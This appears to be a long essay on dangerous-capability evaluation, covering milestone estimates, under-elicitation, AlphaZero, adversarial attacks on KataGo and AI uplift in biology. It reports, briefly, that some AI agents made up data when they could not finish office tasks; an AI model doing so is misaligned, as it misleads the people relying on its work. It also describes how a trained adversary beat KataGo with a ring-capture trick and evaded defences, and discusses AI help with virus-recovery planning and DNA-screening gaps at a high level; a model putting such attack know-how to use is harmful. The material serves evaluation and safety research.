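In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used the same multiplication on real models. Their "milestone method" was for tasks so hard that a model almost never completes them. They divided a task into milestones, started the model at each one as if it had passed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a complete success, but the estimate is right only if the model has to pass every milestone in the set order.

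*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. The tasks involved logic, maths and running code. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times, to compare the multiplied estimate with the actual success rate.

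The researchers first counted a run as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer in the right order. By this measure, the actual success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5 per cent confidence interval on just one of the ten tasks. When they judged runs only by the final answer, which is usually all that matters in practice, the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

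The researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have favoured the method, but models still found other routes. In one maths problem, the expected solution used kilometres per hour and the model worked in marathons per hour. But models also occasionally guessed an intermediate result, or solved a step without submitting it, so seven out of ten overstates how often a different route was responsible for the extra successes. The models are also more than two years old, and the experiment doesn't show how often current ones depart from a prescribed sequence.

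The method works better for tasks whose steps must all be done in a set order. One of DeepMind's tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading software, creating the wallet and generating an address. A model probably could not skip or reorder those milestones. But when a model has to fix several bugs in a large program, it can often start with any of them, so a fixed sequence would exclude most of the ways to succeed.

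When a model failed a milestone on every attempt, DeepMind brought in a human expert. The model proposed several next actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and the expert chose the first that seemed to make progress. If this was number *i* on the list, the evaluators multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even if the expert accepts the first proposal at every step of a ten-step task, the estimate is only (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent. Højmark and colleagues found that this method badly underestimated the success rate on every task, which they attribute to the formula. The expert could also bias the estimate by passing over a proposal that looked wrong but would have worked.

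*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guarantee can depend on the list of steps. It works out what evaluators can conclude when a model fails every run at every milestone, and applies this to a DeepMind result in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, this record supports, on certain assumptions, 97.5 per cent confidence that a model's chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent over 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the guarantee covers only ten attempts.

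One assumption is that "no alternative route exists", and the runs do not test it. If an unlisted route worked one time in 50, the 1 per cent guarantee would be false even for a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the four milestones need not be the only way to the goal. Their proof is useful partly because it makes the absence of other routes an explicit condition, which a reviewer can ask a developer to defend.

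### Training a model to work like a person

Hubinger thought that evaluators could probably trust training on examples until models were well beyond human ability. His main concern was that a model might interfere with its own training, which would take a detailed understanding of how that training worked. Josh Clymer disagreed in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), and worried about "more boring failures". For example, a model may do worse by copying people than by working in a way that suits it.

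The invented game shows how this could happen. Suppose evaluators train the program on recordings of expert play, and its success at the hard third step rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Its chance of completing Route A triples, to about 20 per cent. The program could have succeeded 56 per cent of the time by Route B, but none of the recordings contain that route, so the evaluators may well believe that they have found the program's limit. If the training has also made the program stick to Route A, its measured performance is now worse than what it could have achieved without training.

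Clymer describes several ways demonstrations can fail to show a model's best performance. A model may be better than people at the whole task, so nobody can demonstrate its best work. It may be worse overall but have a particular advantage, such as knowing far more facts than any one person. Or its best strategy may be hard for people to guess. Prompting can have a similar problem, because a model that has learned to imitate people may respond to an instruction as a person would, even when it could have worked out a better approach. Reinforcement learning can explore more widely, but Clymer notes that there may be too many possible strategies to search.

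As evidence that AI agents already work differently from humans, Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that Google uses in its own evaluations. Agents can run a function that scores their current solution, and they ran it about eight times as often as the human engineers did. Checking the score often makes sense if you can produce candidate solutions quickly and with little effort. An agent trained on recordings of the engineers would probably learn to check less often, and might do worse as a result. But this difference in working habits does not show that the agents avoided a step the engineers found hard, or that imitating the engineers would have lowered the agents' scores.

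*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence, comparing 48 professionals with four AI agent set-ups on 16 office tasks that covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers recorded the people's keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens, collected the same kind of record from the agents, and used a language model to divide each record into meaningful steps. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual work such as designing a logo, for which people used graphical tools. Even agents built to click and type like a human user did this.

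A test of skill with graphical design tools could therefore be a poor guide to whether these agents can produce a logo. But the agents' work was of lower quality than people's, although it took at least 88 per cent less time and cost at least 90 per cent less. Some agents made up data when they could not complete a task properly. A system that works in an unfamiliar way may have a capability that the usual tests miss, or it may just be doing the job badly, and evaluators have to check the result to find out which.

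### Other ways to misjudge an unfamiliar system

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student might pass a test by cheating, or panic and fail one they had the ability to pass. Researchers readily accept that a language model might pass a test without having the ability behind it, but Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are much slower to accept that a model might fail despite having the ability.

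The first mistake, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failure shows a lack of competence when something incidental to the ability caused it. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Evaluators call a similar problem under-elicitation.

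*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the simpler example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test. The dog fails because it cannot read, not because it is stupid, so the test does not work for dogs even though it works well for people. If the job were proofreading, however, the same failure would show that the dog could not do it, because proofreading requires reading.

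The second mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", which is to deny that a successful system is competent because it does not work as people do. Competence depends on how general the system's method is. Their example is addition. If a model has learned a general procedure that gives the right answer for new numbers, it can add, even if no person adds that way. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

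By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the network that exploited the Q*bert bug could fairly be called not good at Q*bert. Its trick failed most of the times it played and would have been useless in any other game, but the network did score nearly a million points. A dangerous-capability evaluation needs a looser standard, because a narrow, unreliable method can still do serious harm if it happens to work on the target.

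The opposite mistake is anthropomorphism, which here means inferring from a model's success that it has the skills a person would have needed. Some of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied could not read the files they had been given, but produced plausible results anyway. Anyone who assumed that these agents had read the files, as they might assume of a colleague who handed over a finished report full of figures, would expect too much of them on the next task.

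These mistakes are easier to tell apart if we imagine a program learning to play an arcade game:

| Mistake | What happens in the test | What the evaluator wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | The program fails level two because of a poor test set-up | It cannot complete level two |
| Taking the human route for the only one | The program really cannot complete level two | It cannot score a million points |
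| Mechanistic chauvinism | The program plays well at every level by an unfamiliar method | It has no real skill |
| Anthropomorphism | The program scores a million through a bug | It has an expert's skills |

These mistakes need different remedies. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts can correct under-elicitation. They don't help an evaluator who has assumed that the human route is the only one, because the failure on level two is real. That evaluator needs to find out whether the score can rise some other way. Evaluators can guard against the last two mistakes by changing the conditions and checking whether the system still succeeds.

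Language models learned from text that people wrote, which makes them more likely to know the human route. They can still take another, as Wang and colleagues' agents did when they wrote code to draw a logo. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start with human abilities as the yardstick, but they argue that these abilities should guide the search without becoming a requirement. They also argue that researchers should revise their idea of an ability as they learn how models actually work.

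## What does chess show about judging a machine by how masters play?

For about fifty years, experts based their predictions of how well computers would play chess partly on whether the programs worked the way good players do. Programs and people can play each other, so we know how those predictions turned out.

### From de Groot to Deep Blue

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. In his 1946 thesis, later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*, he reported that even grandmasters seriously considered only a few moves, usually looked at fewer than a hundred positions, and did not calculate much further ahead than weaker players. The grandmasters noticed the good moves sooner, apparently because they recognised familiar patterns.

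It seemed to follow that a strong program would have to be selective too. The number of possible sequences also suggested this. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves for each side means considering about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had compared programs that examine every move to a fixed depth with programs that examine only promising moves, and expected more from the selective kind.

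Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who held the world chess title three times between 1948 and 1963, spent decades trying to build a chess program that reasoned as he did. The program, Pioneer, was meant to pick out targets on the board, work out the paths by which pieces could attack or defend them, and ignore everything else. It solved some difficult composed positions but never became a competitive player.

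Programs that relied on search did much better. One from Northwestern University, called Chess, won eight of the ten main American computer tournaments held between 1970 and 1979. In 1973 its programmers gave up selective search and had it examine every move to a fixed depth. This was practical because of a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, in which the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already found. Pruning gives the same answer as a full search, and in the best case it cuts 729 million sequences to about 54,000. Selective programs still won sometimes, as when CHAOS, which used chess knowledge to look at fewer positions, beat Northwestern's program at the first computer world championship in 1974. But a program that searched every move got better whenever computers got faster, even if its programmers learned nothing new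 about chess.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess player, bet a group of AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1976 he speculated that no program would become an International Master before 2000 and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He cited a lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Northwestern's program 3½–1½, but in 1989 the machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

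Douglas Hofstadter made a similar prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also discussed de Groot's experiments. He thought a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might well get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Its engineers and the grandmasters who advised them had put a lot of human knowledge into its detailed rules for judging positions. But it did not choose what to look at the way a master does, an ability that de Groot's work had made seem essential.

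The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew on this history in *The Bitter Lesson*, a widely read 2019 essay, to argue that methods that can exploit more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human understanding. He was giving advice about research over decades. His argument gives evaluators a general reason to expect unfamiliar routes, but not a way to tell whether a particular system has found one.

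### How AlphaZero taught itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero also did without the handwritten rules. It learned from only the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*).

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At the start of training these numbers are random, so AlphaZero plays randomly. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. AlphaZero then usually plays one of the moves it has explored most.

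At the end of the game, the training software adjusts the network. It moves the estimate for each position, *v*, towards the actual result, *z*. It also moves the network's probabilities, **p**, towards the proportions in which the search explored the moves, **π**. To do both at once, it reduces

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. A better network makes the next search better, and a better search gives the network something better to imitate.

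AlphaZero trained for chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the trained system won 155, lost six and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was examining one ten-thousandth as many positions. With a thirtieth of the time, chess24 reports, it lost. These ratios make AlphaZero look more efficient than it was, because judging a position with a large neural network takes much more computation than applying Stockfish's rules, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware.

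A companion article by DeepMind, *AlphaZero* (2018), compares how much each kind of player searches before a move:

| Player | Moves searched per decision | Where its judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human grandmaster | Hundreds | Study and experience |
| AlphaZero | Tens of thousands | Games against itself |
| Leading conventional engines | Tens of millions | Rules written with the help of strong players |

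Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". Its success showed that Shannon and Botvinnik were right to think a selective program could be very strong. Their successors were wrong to treat selectivity as necessary, as Deep Blue had already shown by beating the world champion without it.

### What researchers found inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it might have learned to represent chess in a way completely foreign to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in its network. They wrote more than a hundred of these concepts as formulas, including king safety and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They fed the network about 100,000 positions from human games and checked whether a weighted sum of its internal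 activity could predict the value of each formula.

Researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activations, and the predictions improved sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's relative values for the pieces also settled close to the ones beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought that AlphaZero had first learned what the pieces were worth and then improved mainly in its understanding of king safety.

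The method shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. A few of Stockfish's formulas, including its score for threats, also became harder to predict as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero's later layers probably contain ideas that the researchers had no formula for.

AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, while recorded human choices widened over five centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, and ended with preferences about as varied as an even choice among seven. The earliest recorded human games mostly began by moving the king's pawn two squares. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the human records come mostly from good players while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. Separate training runs also produced different preferences.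 In one well-known opening, one run gave 89 per cent of its probability to a reply that another run gave almost none, though people consider the two runs' most probable replies equally good.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they looked for a pattern of network activity that separated the continuation AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero play similar positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The first test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

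They turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders. Each player first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
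| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four players and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show whether the players learned the concepts or learned to expect strange moves. The scores also measured only how often players chose AlphaZero's move.

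In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about queen sacrifices, but this player had not thought of combining them here. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but decided against it.

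The low scores in the first round matter most for threat modelling. Some of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of these moves, although they could follow the reasoning once they saw it. Experts listing possible routes may likewise leave out one they could understand. However, the researchers picked unusual positions, so the scores do not show how often AlphaZero and grandmasters would disagree in an ordinary game.

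### A failed forecast and a failed measurement

The predictions about computer chess failed, but the measurements did not. Chess players have ratings based on their results. Under the usual system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings and a draw counts as half a point. AlphaZero's expected score against Stockfish, judging by their match, was 0.5745, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. The formula contains nothing about how either player chooses its moves, so it can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting how.

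The 1978 match was therefore a fair test of whether a program could beat Levy, and Northwestern's could not yet do so. The mistake was to conclude from the programs' lack of insight that they had decades to go. If chess officials had instead tested programs on skills they thought a champion must have, such as narrowing a position down to three sensible moves or explaining a long-term plan, Deep Blue could have failed both tests in the week it beat Kasparov.

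Dangerous-capability evaluations often combine a measurement with a forecast of this kind. A developer may measure quite accurately how well a model performs one phase of a cyberattack. If the developer then concludes that the model could not carry out the whole attack, it is predicting a result from a method, as Hofstadter did. Simulating the whole attack is closer to a chess match because it tests the result more directly.

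### When a weak player beats a superhuman one

Results can also mislead if they come from games against the wrong opponents. The clearest example is Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), programmers never found handwritten rules that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn the game from human records or self-play. KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, plays far better than any professional.

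In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat the Go AI KataGo. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could also consult to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own moves. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. When the researchers blocked the trick, the program lost all 1,000 test games.

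Researchers trained another program to play against the Go program KataGo, and it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training the program took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

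The program that beat KataGo was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games, so nobody who rated this program in ordinary games would have expected it to beat KataGo even once. The formula assumes that strength is a single scale, on which a player who loses to amateurs must also lose to anyone who beats professionals. That assumption failed here because amateurs could beat the program, the program could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat amateurs.

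An evaluator could easily make the same mistake about a dangerous capability. To find out whether a system can defeat a particular defence, the evaluator has to test it against that defence and let it practise. The system's results on general tests of skill may be as uninformative as this program's results against amateurs.

The attack did not require special access either. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. People had used KataGo for years, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

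Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which was to train the program on examples of the attack. The resulting versions never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92 per cent of its games against them. Next, the researchers trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds against improving attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, beat it 81 per cent of the time. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily defend against once they know about it, so a program's success against every known attack was poor evidence that it could withstand a new one.

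### Where the analogy stops

AlphaZero could find unfamiliar ways to win because chess has fixed rules and each game ends with a clear result. It played millions of games quickly and could lose any number of them without consequences. At one game a day, a million games would have taken more than 2,700 years. An attacker working against a real organisation usually gets few attempts, may alert the defenders by failing, and may not find out why an attempt failed. Trial and error is therefore much less likely to produce a new method there than in a board game.

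Chess is a better comparison where an AI system can practise on an accurate copy of its target, as the attacker in Go did. However, a chess game is easier to score than a partial success in the real world, and a real attacker is not limited to a published list of legal moves. The history of chess shows that experts can be wrong about which steps are necessary, but we can't use it to estimate how often they are wrong in other fields.

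### A counterexample in mathematics

Mathematics shares one of chess's advantages, since experts can check a proof whatever method produced it. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points lie on a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. The Decoder reports that they needed only one week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture.

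Experts differ over how original such work is. Physics World quotes University of Toronto number theorist Arul Shankar, who said in an OpenAI announcement that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which covers the unit distance result among others, classes most of AI's recent advances in mathematics as either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The two views are compatible, because it can take an original idea to see that a known technique applies. A model tested only on the methods specialists had tried on Erdős's problem might have looked unable to solve it, even though the ideas needed came from an existing branch of mathematics.

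## What do protein design and laboratory trials show about routes in biology?

A biologist usually has to make something to see whether it works, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. Evaluators often treat this physical work as the bottleneck and assume that novices cannot do harm because they lack laboratory skill. AI systems have found new routes in parts of biology that can be done on a computer. There is less evidence about laboratory work, and specialists disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

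### How AlphaFold predicted protein shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years.

A computer can't try every shape a protein might take. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The obvious way to compute the shape was to simulate the forces between the atoms and follow the chain in tiny steps of time as it folded, but for most proteins that takes far too much computing power.

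DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. It learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures, according to the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). For a new protein, AlphaFold first searches for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids that are far apart on the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. A neural network combines these clues with the patterns it has learned, repeatedly revises its estimate of the amino acids' relative positions, and converts the result into positions in space. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

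Researchers test such programs in a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. AlphaFold's first version won in 2018. Its second version had a median score of 92.4 in 2020, and 87 on the hardest class of proteins. Scores of around 90 are about as good as experiments. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

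AlphaFold would have failed a test of whether AI could simulate protein folding, and it still would. Simulation was the bottleneck on one route to finding a protein's shape, and AlphaFold uses a different one. Biologists had known for years that paired changes in a protein's sequence during evolution carry information about its shape, and DeepMind's researchers built a system to use that information, so AlphaFold did not discover this route by itself.

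Unlike AlphaZero, which generated its own training games, AlphaFold needed the results of decades of laboratory work. The National Academies therefore treat the appearance of large, good datasets as the leading sign that a new biological capability may be coming.

### From predicting proteins to designing genomes

Generative design reverses the problem. The researcher starts with a shape or function and uses a program to generate sequences likely to have it, including sequences not found in nature. David Baker received the other half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer.

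A whole genome is harder to design than a protein. McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that a protein is self-contained, while even the simplest genome has several genes that have to work together, and a single mutation can stop the whole genome from working.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) nevertheless produced working genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Their models had learned from millions of genomes, much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers used a small, well-studied natural bacteriophage as a template and had the models generate thousands of candidates. They then made and tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

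All 16 differed from every known natural bacteriophage. One packaged its DNA with a protein from a distantly related virus. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. The researchers hope to use such designs against bacterial infections that no longer respond to other treatments.

The models therefore found working combinations that nobody had recorded in nature, but people did much of the work. CSIS notes that the study needed expert researchers, specially trained models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. It concludes that the result matters more for a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider than for a novice.

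Finding a working design also required a lot of laboratory testing, because only slightly more than 5 per cent of the tested designs worked. If each design has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that can test only ten has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none that work. A better model could reduce the number of tests needed.

The Congressional Research Service quotes Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel prize for her work on gene editing, as saying in June 2026 that she was not seeing chatbots "coming up with a brand-new idea". The bacteriophage result is compatible with her remark, because King and colleagues did not use a chatbot and the idea of designing a genome this way was theirs. Even when people come up with the project, an AI system can produce a design that no person would have written.

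### What the National Academies thought possible

The National Academies published their report in March 2025, about 17 months before the bacteriophage paper appeared. The committee considered three ways someone might misuse biological AI tools. It judged that existing tools could design simple biomolecules, including toxins, although the resulting threat would probably be local. The tools were of limited use for making an existing disease agent more harmful. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

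King and colleagues started from a natural virus instead of designing one from scratch, and they worked on viruses that cannot infect people, so they did not quite do what the committee had said was impossible. The committee was mainly concerned about a virus that could cause an epidemic, and it thought too little was known about how genetic sequences affect disease and transmission. The bacteriophage study does not fill that gap, but it does show that AI design had moved from single proteins to complete viral genomes sooner than a reader of the committee's report might have expected.

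The National Academies had also recognized that their assessment could become outdated. They recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which particular developments would prompt a new assessment. One of these was an AI model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. It is debatable whether 16 successes in nearly 300 attempts count as "predictably", but this trigger has the important strength of specifying a result while leaving the method open. Another suggested trigger, the appearance of particular kinds of data, would give earlier warning but would miss a model that gained this ability without those data.

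Safeguards can depend on past routes too. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that software for screening DNA orders relied on known sequences and missed some sequences that AI had redesigned. They also reported that an update then improved the software.

### Uplift studies

Computer design is only part of biology, so evaluators also want to know how much AI helps people with the rest. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify a study's design or what the study estimates, so two "uplift studies" can measure quite different things.

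Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it.

If U is 1, the AI made no difference. If nobody can do the task alone but some people can do it with AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the AI has created a new capability. They also recommend a third group, in which the AI works alone. A person with an AI assistant still chooses most of the actions, so the first two groups mainly show whether AI helps people along routes they can follow. An AI working alone may choose different actions, so the third group could reveal unfamiliar routes.

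The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether AI helps non-experts write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with people who had only the internet, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

How much a 4.7-fold increase in odds raises the success rate depends on the internet group's rate. If 10 per cent of that group had succeeded, their odds would have been one to nine. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34 per cent, which is 3.4 times as high. If half the group had succeeded, the rate would have risen to about 82 per cent, which is less than twice as high. Either way, the finding shows a large improvement in planning, but not that the same people could have carried out their plans.

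*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a similar result from eight sets of biology tasks that people did on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. According to the review, people with some university training in biology are likely to benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

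### The 153-person laboratory trial

The largest published test of physical laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

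The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that researchers employ in gene therapy. Participants worked alone, received no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. They had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

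The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The estimate is uncertain because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

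Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then test whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold increase. The confidence interval in this trial excludes an increase that large for novices with these models and eight weeks to work, but it doesn't exclude a doubling.

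Other measures from the trial favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

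Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite in internal studies, in which novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and those who consulted it more did better. Neither pattern proves much about cause, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench, and people who are struggling may also ask more questions.

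### What stopped the novices?

Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people normally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half the internet group managed it without one. Assembling pieces of DNA was much harder than expected. An evaluator who had relied on the specialists would have chosen the wrong step as the bottleneck, even for human beginners.

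In the DNA assembly task, many people requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after checking participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. At first the difficulty also looked like a lack of manual skill, because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded.

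| Stage of the DNA assembly task (AI group) | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the novices who made the right choices, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with 21 per cent on the original count. The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, about half of the 60 could not have succeeded in the laboratory because they had already made a wrong choice at a step that needed only a computer, and the models had often given them bad advice.

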